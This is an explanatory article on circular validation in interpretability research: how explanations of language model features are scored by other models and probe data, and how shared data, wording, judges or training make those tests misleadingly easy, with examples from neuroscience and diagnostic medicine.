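# Circular validation in interpretability: checking explanations of AI models with data that other models found or wrote

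## How explanations of AI models are tested, and what makes a test circular

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models work on the inside. The developers of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) choose a training process, which automatically sets the model's billions of numbers. Researchers then break the trained model into parts and try to describe what each part does, usually in a short phrase. One hope is that these descriptions will help in alignment audits, in which auditors check a model for unintended aims and habits that may not show in its answers.

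An explanation of an AI model can be wrong, so researchers test it on example inputs. Other AI systems now often find or write those inputs, and a model often grades the result as well. This can lead to circular validation, in which a wrong explanation passes its test because whatever caused the mistake also influenced the test.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: decomposing the model, describing its parts, and validating the descriptions. They treat a description as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it, and they complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions without testing them. Researchers usually describe a part by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and naming what those inputs have in common. Sharkey and colleagues point out that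 this tends to produce a plausible description even for a part picked arbitrarily. Plausibility is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct, and most of the evidence has to come from testing it.

### A feature and its explanation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. The subject model is the model whose activations researchers are trying to explain. A neuron is one position in one of these lists. Early work tried to explain neurons one at a time, which was difficult because many of them are active on several unrelated kinds of text.

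Researchers most often address that difficulty with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the subject model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activations. Each entry in the list tends to be easier to describe than a neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studies autoencoders with lists of about 16,000 to 262,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 are non-zero at a time. "Feature" here means any neuron, or any direction in the activations, that somebody has given a meaning.

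A feature might be active when a chatbot writes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and someone who reads a few dozen such passages might explain it as "text that declines a request". That plausible explanation could be wrong, as a real case shows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to split up the direction that marks refusals in a model's activations. This produced a set of features for manner of speaking, including separate ones for apology, polite modal phrasing, deferential officialese and the stock opening of a refusal. Only the feature for the opening writes the token that carries the causal effect.

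If the feature in the example actually represents apology, the explanation "text that declines a request" is wrong, but it still fits nearly every polite refusal a chatbot writes. A blunt refusal with no apology, or an apology that refuses nothing ("sorry I'm late"), would expose the mistake. The wrong explanation will pass a test that contains neither.

### The testing loop

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the automated version of the test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 a set of passages together with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on given text. Researchers call this method explain-then-simulate. OpenAI, where the group worked, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over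 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or more, and the company said the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation might fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it describes only a correlation.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate current practice: this one and Delphi, which comes from the research group EleutherAI and costs about 150 times less to run. Delphi is Paulo and colleagues' software, and their procedure is a typical example of the loop. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens, and gave the passages to an explainer (the person or model that writes the explanation), which was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The explainer wrote a phrase like "text that declines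 a request". To test the phrase, they drew 100 passages in which the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its range of strength, and 100 in which it was not. A scorer, also a language model, had to use the phrase to tell which passages had the feature active.

Three scores are in common use, and they differ in what the scorer has to do.

Simulation is the score of Bills and colleagues. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage and predicts how active the feature is at every token. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes the result as an ordinary correlation over all the tokens of all the passages together:

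r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the true activation at a token, p is the predicted activation, and the bars stand for averages. A perfect prediction gives 1 and a useless one gives about 0. Because the method takes a lot of computation, researchers usually run it on a small set of passages, some that activate the feature most and some drawn at random.

Detection requires less of the scorer, which reads the explanation and a whole passage and says whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the scorer says whether the explanation describes them. The marked tokens are ones where the feature was active in some passages but not in others. Chen scores both tasks by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true cases the scorer accepts and the share of false cases it rejects. In detection,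 a scorer that accepts 80 of 100 active passages and rejects 90 of 100 inactive ones gets 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The two tasks catch different mistakes. An explanation that names the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues advise using more than one score. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent agreement, but the people and the scorer could still disagree on many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) calls its features interpretable based on median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, so an explanation can get a typical score even if the scorer using it misjudges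 about one passage in four.

Work on image models often goes in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for it in the activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the standard tool for this, the concept activation vector. The researcher gathers photos of, say, striped objects and a second set of random photos, runs both through the subject model, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The vector for "striped" is at right angles to that boundary and points towards the activations from the striped photos. The accompanying score, TCAV, is the share of images in a class (zebras, for instance) for which a small step along the vector would raise the model's score for that class.

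A concept vector depends more on the choice of examples than a sparse autoencoder feature does, because the vector is computed from the chosen photos, while the feature exists before anyone chooses test passages for it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector depends on which random photos the analyst drew and on chance in training the classifier. *α-TCAV* (2026) goes further and treats the vector as a random quantity with its own distribution. Both papers address chance variation rather than systematic bias in the photos, which remains even if the analyst draws more photos from the same biased source.

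### Who does what in a test

Testing an explanation involves four roles. A supplier, which may be a collection of web text, a search system, a language model or an image generator, provides the inputs. The subject model turns the inputs into activations. A labeller identifies which inputs are instances of the explained concept, for example which passages decline a request. A scorer judges whether the labels match the activations. Circularity can arise when one system holds several of these roles.

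*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for grading feature descriptions, distinguishes the subject model, a natural dataset and an evaluating model more explicitly than most work does. But the evaluating model has two jobs. To measure clarity, it writes new passages from the description, and the test is whether those passages activate the feature more than ordinary text does. To measure responsiveness, it rates existing passages from 0 to 2 by how clearly they express the concept, and the test is whether the highly rated passages are the ones with high activations.

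| Test | Supplier of the inputs | Who labels them | What the subject model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, as Paulo and colleagues run it | Web text, sorted by activation | The scorer model, using the explanation | True activations, which serve as the answer key |
| Clarity, in Puri and colleagues | The evaluating model writes the positive cases; a text collection provides the rest | The same model, by writing them to order | Activations on both sets |
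| Responsiveness, in Puri and colleagues | A text collection, sampled by activation | The evaluating model, by rating | Activations to compare with the ratings |
| Concept vector | The analyst, or whatever source the analyst uses | The analyst, by sorting photos into two sets | Activations from which the vector is computed |

The last column limits how circular such tests can be, because activations are measurements. A supplier with a narrow concept of refusal cannot make a feature active on a text where it is inactive. It can only choose which texts the feature is measured on and, if it also does the labelling, how those texts are labelled.

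Suppose a feature is explained as responding to "text that declines a request", and a text generator writes a thousand refusals in its usual style to test this. If the feature actually responds to the names of chemicals, it will stay at zero on every refusal that doesn't mention one, and the explanation will correctly fail. But if the feature responds to apologies and the generator opens every refusal with one, all thousand activations will be real and will agree with the explanation, even though it is wrong. A generator's bias makes the test misleading when its habits match what the feature actually tracks. This is something of a coincidence, but not a rare one if the explainer went wrong by looking at the same kind of text.

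The limit is looser for concept vectors. If every photo of stripes shows a zebra standing on grass, the activations are real, but the vector may represent grass instead of stripes.

### Four forms of circularity

A circular check is a test that a wrong explanation is more likely to pass because whatever made the explanation wrong also shaped the test. The comparison is with a test of the same size whose examples and judge came from elsewhere. A test can be too easy without being circular. If all the contrasting passages are recipes and match reports, the explanations "text that declines a request", "an apology" and "a chatbot talking" might all pass because none of those passages fits any of them, even if the explainer and the test have no connection. A circular check can still give the right verdict, since the explanation may be true, but it is weaker evidence than its score suggests.

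The link can run through the data, through the wording of the explanation, through the judge, or through what the systems learned in training.

The data route is the best understood, because neuroscientists have debated it for years under the name "double dipping", which means using the same data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates the problem. People in a brain scanner judged pictured objects as animate or inanimate in one task and as pleasant or unpleasant in another. The researchers tested whether the scans revealed which task a person was doing. They first used all the data to pick the voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) that differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, and it was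 right more than 90% of the time. Random numbers put through the same steps gave equivalent results. When the researchers redid the selection with independent data, accuracy at identifying the task fell to chance for both the scans and the random numbers. The classifier could still identify only the category of the pictured object, with about 75% accuracy.

Splitting the data into odd and even runs did not help, because the selection had already used both halves. An interpretability team would have the same problem if it searched 100,000 features for the one that best matches refusals across all its text, then set aside half of that text for testing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that the papers' main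 claims were wrong, since the distortion may be small in many of them. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, later estimated that a related fault, presenting existing knowledge as new discovery, had affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade.

A milder version of this circularity is common in interpretability. An explainer describes a feature from its strongest examples, and the test then also draws heavily on the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues criticise this practice, so their own test samples the whole range of activation. Puri and colleagues base their descriptions on one part of the Pile, a large public text collection, and take their test passages from another. This avoids repeated passages, but the two parts still share any peculiarities of the collection.

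The wording of the explanation can also determine which examples are used to test it. For example, a researcher enters "text that declines a request" into a search system, or asks a language model to write such texts, and counts all the results as positive cases. In studies of diagnostic tests, the corresponding error is called incorporation bias, and it arises when researchers use the result of the test under study to help decide who has the disease. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) cites a study of how well the blood protein troponin T predicts major cardiac events. The study had defined one of those events by a raised troponin T. Incorporation bias raises both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the test finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Ransohoff and Feinstein had warned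 decades earlier that interpreting the test and establishing the diagnosis must be independent of each other.

The parallel with the troponin study is imperfect, because that study's result was partly settled by definition, whereas passages found with the explanation's words still have to activate the feature. Sometimes they do not, and the test then exposes a faulty explanation. For example, one feature in Puri and colleagues responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its description was only "belt". That description scored high on ordinary text. When the evaluating model wrote passages to match it, the feature did not pick them out well, because a writer asked for belts will mostly write about belts people wear. This showed that the explanation was too broad.

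It is much harder to catch an explanation that is too narrow by testing it on passages written to match it. Suppose a feature is active on refusals and also on rejection letters from publishers. Passages written to match "a chatbot declines a request" will all activate the feature, but none will be a rejection letter from a publisher. Finding what an explanation leaves out requires text that was not chosen to match it. Puri and colleagues use ordinary text for a further measure, purity, which checks whether other things also activate the feature.

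Using the same model to write and score explanations is perhaps the most common arrangement. GPT-4 both wrote the 2023 explanations and simulated activations from them. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes its explainer and scorer as separate but uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the base for both. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how much the procedure's settings affect the scores, also has a Gemini model generate and score the explanations. The arrangement is cheap and convenient, but the worry is that the same model both writes the explanation and interprets it. Suppose a model picks up on apologetic wording in a feature's examples but writes "declines a request". If the same model, as scorer, takes that phrase to mean apologetic wording, it will accept apologetic refusals and pass over a curt "No", and its predictions will match an apology feature very well. A human reader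 would take the phrase literally, expect the feature to be active on the curt refusal, and find it inactive.

Kohn and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. In a study of a blood test, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure. They did not know the blood test results, but they could see the chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, but this result mainly shows how much the cardiologists relied on the X-rays.

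Some evidence suggests that explanations that score well when tested with the model that wrote them do badly on other tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that mention the concept in GPT-4's explanation of it, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal effect. These tests were also stricter than the original one, so the result doesn't show how much of the original score came from GPT-4 grading itself.

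A test can still be circular when a different system fills each role, if the systems all learned from the same material. Much text on the web now shows chatbots refusing requests, mostly in the same few apologetic sentences. An explainer from one company, a text generator from another and a scorer from a third may all have learned from this text what a refusal looks like. The medical literature also covers this problem, which it calls an imperfect reference standard. Kohn and colleagues explain that a test looks better than it is when its errors are correlated with those of the reference standard, and worse when the errors are independent.

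Suppose a test and the standard it is checked against are each wrong on one case in ten. If they are wrong on the same cases, they always agree, and the test appears perfect. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), which is 82% of the time. The test's true accuracy is 90% in either case. An auditor who sees two models agree on everything can't tell from the agreement alone whether both are right or both make the same mistakes. *When Diagnosis Meets Reality*, a 2026 malaria study, included a routine test in the standard used to judge that test for one secondary analysis, and warns that this makes the routine test, and any other test that agrees with it, look more accurate than it is.

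Shared training material can also contain the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined AI agents that run interpretability experiments on their own. Researchers grade these agents by whether they reach conclusions that human experts have already published, which the agents may do from memory or by an informed guess. Chen faced the same doubt about a scorer when comparing GPT-4's simulations with those of Jev, a commercial model that picks among fixed answers. Jev did better, but it may have seen OpenAI's explanations and activations in training, since they have been public since 2023 and Jev's maker does not disclose what it trained on. Comparing two lists of files is enough to find a repeated passage, but outsiders mostly cannot check for overlap in training material because those lists are not public.

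## How the choice and preparation of examples changes the result

Every test of an explanation depends on its probe data, the example inputs that researchers run through the subject model. A neuron's explanation can change with the probe data, and the score of a given explanation can change with how researchers cut and mark the passages. Both effects appear even with ordinary collections of photos and web text, without a search system or a generator.

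### One classifier, two image collections

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same image classifier twice with different probe data. The classifier sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The two probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both come with labels for the objects in each image.

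The study explained neurons with NetDissect, which compares the parts of an image where a neuron is strongly active with the parts labelled as each concept. The score for each concept is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest score, and a score above 0.04 counts as a strong response. A total of 123 neurons passed that threshold on both ADE20k and Pascal, and 69 of them received very different labels from the two datasets (the paper's main text gives 60, its full table 69). Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

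A neuron can respond to several things, so both labels might have been right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both concepts. Some of the disagreement comes from weak labels. Neuron 257 is labeled "tent" on ADE20k with a score of 0.042, just above the threshold, and "bus" on Pascal with a score of 0.279. But neuron 446 scored 0.193 for "pool table" on ADE20k and 0.086 for "television" on Pascal, both well above the threshold.

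Concept vectors varied just as much. The researchers trained vectors for 32 concepts on each collection, and the vectors identified their concepts well in that collection. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two analysts could therefore each have a vector for "rock" that works well on their own photos, even though the two vectors point in almost unrelated directions.

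Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the collections contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and "dog" was among the main concepts explaining the cornfield class when they used Pascal, but not ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

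They advise choosing probe data that resemble the model's training data, and they suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained only the classifier's last layer, using the probe images, to reproduce the classifier's own predictions. The retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. For a bird classifier whose probe images should closely match its training images, agreement was 89.3%.

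A test on fresh images from the same collection would be unlikely to expose the problem. A team that had only Pascal would label neuron 239 "horse", and the label would probably pass a test on Pascal images the team had set aside. The validation would be circular because the label and the test images came from the same collection.

### Text collections, and why more of the same data does not help

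Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, can look as if it stands for one simple concept when it encodes something much more complicated. The neuron's explanation depends on the text from which researchers take the examples that activate it most strongly. Directions that combine many neurons produced the same illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections, which cover only a small part of the sentences people could write.

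A feature that responds to apologies could be mistaken for one that responds only to refusals. Its strongest examples in a collection of chatbot logs might nearly all be refusals, while in a collection of private letters they would be apologies for late replies and forgotten birthdays. An explainer who saw only the logs would write a convincing explanation that left out these other apologies.

It is tempting to fix this by collecting more examples, but that addresses a different kind of error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the labelling of neurons as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training searches for a model that fits a human concept, while labelling searches a list of concepts for the one that best fits a neuron. This lets them borrow standard results about how well a sample represents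 the source it came from. Suppose the list has |C| concepts and the probe data are n independent draws. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is within

r = √[ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n]

of its true accuracy. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, which is quite precise. Rare concepts can be much harder. One common score is the chance that a neuron is more active on an image with the concept than on an image without it. For that score, n in the formula shrinks to nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. If one image in a thousand contains it, r grows to about 0.73, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

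"True accuracy" here means accuracy on the source of the images. An auditor cares about the target distribution, the range of inputs for which the explanation is meant to hold, and the guarantee covers that only if the images came from it. Even a million photos like Pascal's would show only what a neuron does on photos of that kind. The same limit applies to the bootstrap method that Yan and colleagues propose, which resamples the probe data many times and returns a set of candidate concepts for each neuron instead of a single label.

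### Settings that move scores more than the autoencoder does

Researchers often use explanation scores to decide which sparse autoencoder design is better. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares how much the scores depend on the design with how much they depend on the test. It covers two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The experiments vary the text collection, the random draw of passages, the explainer, the wording of the explanation and the autoencoder design.

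For every score on both models, the testing choices together accounted for more of the variation than the design, which never accounted for more than 15%. On Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for at least half of the variation in simulation scores.

Five draws each took 10 passages from the 100 on which a feature was most active. The average simulation score of about 240 Pythia features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 across the draws, although the features, the explainer and the text collection stayed the same. For feature 2208, the score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 even though all five draws led to nearly identical explanations. The instability seems to come from the passages used for scoring.

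The paper measures reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the setting changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
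|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Fuzzing does poorly in every row. For the other three scores, the top ten features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. This matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose features for closer study.

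Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature that tracks programming syntax ought to score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But rankings also failed to carry over between the Pile and C4, another large collection of general web text, where specialised features are a less likely explanation. Detection tests used at most ten active and ten inactive passages per feature, so larger tests may well give steadier results. The paper acknowledges that the good results for wording may be inflated, because the Gemini model that scored the explanations had also written the paraphrases.

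Paulo and colleagues got significantly higher scores when the explainer saw passages from a feature's whole range of activation instead of only those that activate it most strongly. Their test also covers the whole range, so part of the gain may come from showing the explainer the same sort of passage that the test uses.

### How marked words give the answer away

Varying the settings cannot reveal a flaw present in all of them, because such a flaw adds no variation. Chen makes this point and looks for such flaws directly with explanation-free rules, which score each test item using only how it was built, without the explanation or the text of the passage. If such a rule scores as well as a language model, the model's score is not, on its own, evidence that the explanation is good.

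Most of Chen's data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, explanations and test results. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing, the test in which the scorer judges marked tokens. A typical run has 20 passages in which the feature is active (the positives) and 5 in which it is not (the negatives). The passages are usually 17 tokens long.

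In a positive example, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. A negative example has no active tokens, so the software gives it as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. This average includes faintly active tokens that are too weak to be marked, so negatives can get more marks than positives. Suppose each positive has four active tokens, with activations of 10, 4, 1 and 0.5. Only the first two reach the threshold of 3, so each positive gets two marks, while each negative gets four. In the stored GPT-2 runs, negatives had 3.6 marks on average and positives had 1.9.

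The position of the marks also helps distinguish positives from negatives. Neuronpedia cuts each GPT-2 passage around the feature's strongest token, so in 91.3% of the positives that token is the ninth of 17 and gets a mark. On negatives, the software marks the same positions throughout a run, because it resets the random number generator to the same starting value each time it picks them. The ninth token is almost never one of those positions.

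Chen's counting rule uses only the number of marks in a passage. It answers "no" if that number equals the number the negatives carry, which Chen supplies, and "yes" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same items and were given the explanation. In one run, every negative had two marks and every positive had one, so the rule got all 25 passages right. Another rule, which answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, reached 0.979, but it relies on the repeated starting value. If the negatives' marks were in truly random positions, it would score 0.880 and no longer be clearly ahead of the models.

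The counting rule uses a large hint that a real scorer does not get, so Chen also tried rules that use only the unlabelled marks in a run. One, which answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run, scored 0.905. Chen had devised it after seeing the data, and another rule from the same batch scored only 0.173, so the high score could have been partly luck. Chen then registered a plan to test the rule, without changing it, on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902 on these, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

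The evidence from a newer model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, is much more limited, with only 27 runs covering 12 features. The counting rule scored 0.981 when given the negatives' mark count, and the language models scored 0.794. The fewer-marks rule, which doesn't use that count, scored 0.837, but the 95% interval for its lead over the models runs from −0.134 to 0.171, so it is unclear which does better. A different rule, which accepts a passage if its marks form one unbroken span, had beaten the models on GPT-2 but scored only 0.730 here. Chen searched for more runs to settle the question and found only one.

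Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's rules. The reconstruction looks reliable: Chen ran a version of the website's scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs, and it produced the same marks on all 50,699 items. The code also reproduced the order of each run's items, which depends on the number of marks. The exact version the website used at the time is unknown.

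The current version of Delphi has a similar problem. It no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the position three-quarters of the way through a negative. Chen built items by following Delphi's code, and a rule that answers "no" whenever that position is marked scored 0.978 on them. SAEBench, a benchmark for autoencoders, uses detection with unmarked passages, so rules based on marks cannot work there.

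### The most a rule can earn from the marks

Chen also proves an upper limit on the score of any rule that reads only the marks. Let q₊ be the share of positives that the rule accepts and q₋ the share of negatives that it accepts. Then

balanced accuracy = ½[q₊ + (1 − q₋)] = ½[1 + (q₊ − q₋)]

The score therefore depends only on the gap between q₊ and q₋. The largest gap that any such rule can achieve is the total variation distance, TV, between the marks on the positives and the marks on the negatives. To calculate it for mark counts, take the difference between the two shares at each count, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. This gives the bound:

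balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

For example, suppose a test has these mark counts:

| Marks on the passage | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| 2 | 35% | 5% | 30 points |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 90 points |

The differences add up to 180 percentage points. The distance is half that, 0.9, so the bound is ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95. The best rule accepts passages with one or two marks, because those are more common among the positives. It accepts 95% of the positives and rejects 95% of the negatives, so it reaches the bound.

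The bound also implies that a rule that counts marks can score 0.969 only if the distance between the distributions of mark counts for positives and negatives within a run averages at least 0.938. If positives and negatives have the same distribution of marks, the distance is zero and every rule that reads only marks scores exactly 0.5. A scorer can then beat chance only by reading something other than marks.

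Chen proposes a standard for when a score counts as evidence about an explanation. The scorer must beat the best rule that uses no explanation on the same items when it reads the real explanation, and must fail to beat that rule when it reads an explanation taken from another feature. Chen wants benchmarks to report the best such rule beside every score, and an auditor could ask for the same.

### Whether the shortcuts change any conclusions

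A shortcut in the data does harm only if the scorers use it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Llama 3.1 70B accepted them only 3.6 points less often, a difference that could be chance. This makes it less likely that Gemini's drop arose only because passages with an off-centre peak are harder to judge. Neither model seems to have used the number of marks as the counting rule does.

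Chen then removed the shortcut by giving the negatives the same patterns of marks as the positives. The counting rule fell to 0.499 and the middle-token rule to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 when Chen reran it on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it did not depend on the marks. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, did slightly better without the shortcut.

Simulation scores have a related weakness. In Neuronpedia's centred passages, predictions of activity on only the middle token correlate at about 0.72 with the true activations. Jev, the commercial model that Chen also compared with GPT-4, scored only 0.478 on these passages with the real explanations. Chen therefore cut new 64-token passages from web text, with the peak in a random place. On these, Jev's score fell to 0.331, but the middle-token prediction fell to 0.003, and Jev scored 0.013 with explanations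 from other features. Jev's lower score is better evidence because a scorer has to use the explanation to get it.

A further experiment suggests that Jev's score dropped because of the length of the passages, not the loss of the centred peak. Using passages of 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006. Preparation can also change the activations that explanations are checked against. When Chen recomputed the activations for Neuronpedia's passages, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 with the special marker that normally begins a text and 0.082 without it.

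These results are a good reason not to read much into a fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 on its own. Chen also cites work in which autoencoders trained on random models score close to ordinary ones. A shortcut that raises every feature's score equally, however, doesn't change how the features rank. Chen compared Jev's scores for 49 features on the stored passages and on the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.732, higher than the 0.512 between Jev's stored-passage scores and those of the middle-token prediction. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, this did not show any harm to the ranking, but the test may not be sensitive enough to detect such harm. When Chen planted an artificial shortcut of varying strength in real data, the test never reported harm in 200 tries at each strength. The planted shortcut hardly changed the ranking, though, so these trials give little evidence of how much harm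 the test could detect.

Chen could recheck only one published comparison between autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with about 16,000, both trained on Gemma 2 9B. The counting rule does slightly worse on the larger autoencoder, so a scorer that followed it would have narrowed the published gap. Removing the mark shortcuts changed the gap by only 0.004 when Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring. But even before that change, Llama's scores had reversed the published order, with the smaller autoencoder ahead by 0.025, a difference that could easily be chance.

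## Examples found by search: how ranking decides what the test sees

If one document in a hundred contains a refusal, a researcher who wants 50 refusals has to go through about 5,000 random documents, and more for rarer concepts. A search system returns 50 results almost at once, which makes it a convenient source of probe data. But it returns the highest-ranked documents, which may differ from ordinary refusals in the way that matters for the feature being tested.

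### From an explanation to a set of passages

The researcher first turns the explanation, such as "text that declines a request", into a query. A language model may then expand the query by guessing what matching documents contain. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) published the prompts they used for this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They were comparing ways to search a text collection for a property, such as a cautious tone, rather than testing explanations, and they used expansion in the rival systems they compared with their own. For keyword search, they asked a language model for ten words or phrases that matching texts would probably contain. For embedding search, they asked for short example phrases, written as if they came from a matching text, and ran each one as a separate query.

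The search system then scores every document. Keyword search rewards documents that share words with the query, and rare words count for more. Embedding search uses a neural network, called a dense retriever, to turn the query q and each document d into lists of m numbers. The score is the inner product of the two lists:

s(q, d) = h₁(q)h₁(d) + h₂(q)h₂(d) + … + hₘ(q)hₘ(d)

Here hᵢ is the i-th number in a list. A document can score well without sharing any words with the query, as long as its numbers are large in the same places as the query's. The system sorts the documents by score, merging the rankings if there were several queries. The researcher keeps the top 50 or so and runs only those through the subject model.

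Jiang and colleagues give two examples of how a model's guesses affect the search results. One query asked for chatbot responses that get stuck in a loop. The expansion phrases included "The sky is blue" repeated several times, and the top result was "Grass is green." The researchers write that the results seem biased towards the expansion phrases. The other query asked for responses that show their reasoning in steps. The search found relevant texts, but they tended to contain the words "step by step reasoning" or something close to them. Responses that reason in steps without saying so were less likely to rank highly.

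The second case is more worrying for a test of an explanation because nobody will notice anything wrong with 50 genuine examples of step-by-step reasoning that all happen to include wording that identifies them as such. In the first case, a reader who checks the results will notice that "Grass is green" is not an example of text stuck in a loop.

Expansion improves search by the usual measures, and embedding search with expansion was the strongest of the rival systems. On the six text collections in the comparison, a language model judged that between 53% and 82% of this system's top ten results had the property in question. A researcher who counts every result as a positive case will therefore include many that lack the property, which lowers the score of a correct explanation. A system can also do well on these measures by returning relevant documents that are not a fair sample of all the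 relevant ones. Jiang and colleagues compared how the systems ordered the relevant documents alone, and found that their own method's order differed more from the others'. Two researchers using different systems could therefore test a feature on different kinds of text, even if all their examples were genuine.

Their own method ranks documents by the activations of sparse autoencoder features whose labels match the query. This is useful for exploring data but would be a bad way to test the labels, because the top results would be documents on which the features are active, whether or not the labels are right.

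### How a top 50 can turn 20% into 90%

Suppose a collection of a million documents holds 10,000 refusals, and 2,000 of them use the stock phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A feature is active only on that phrase. Given the feature's strongest examples, all of which are refusals, an explainer has labeled it "refusals".

A researcher now searches for refusals and takes the top 50 results. All 50 are refusals, and 45 contain the stock phrase. The feature is active on 45 of the 50, so the explanation seems right 90% of the time. The activations in the test are real and the labels are correct, but the feature is active on only 2,000 of all 10,000 refusals, so the true figure is 20%.

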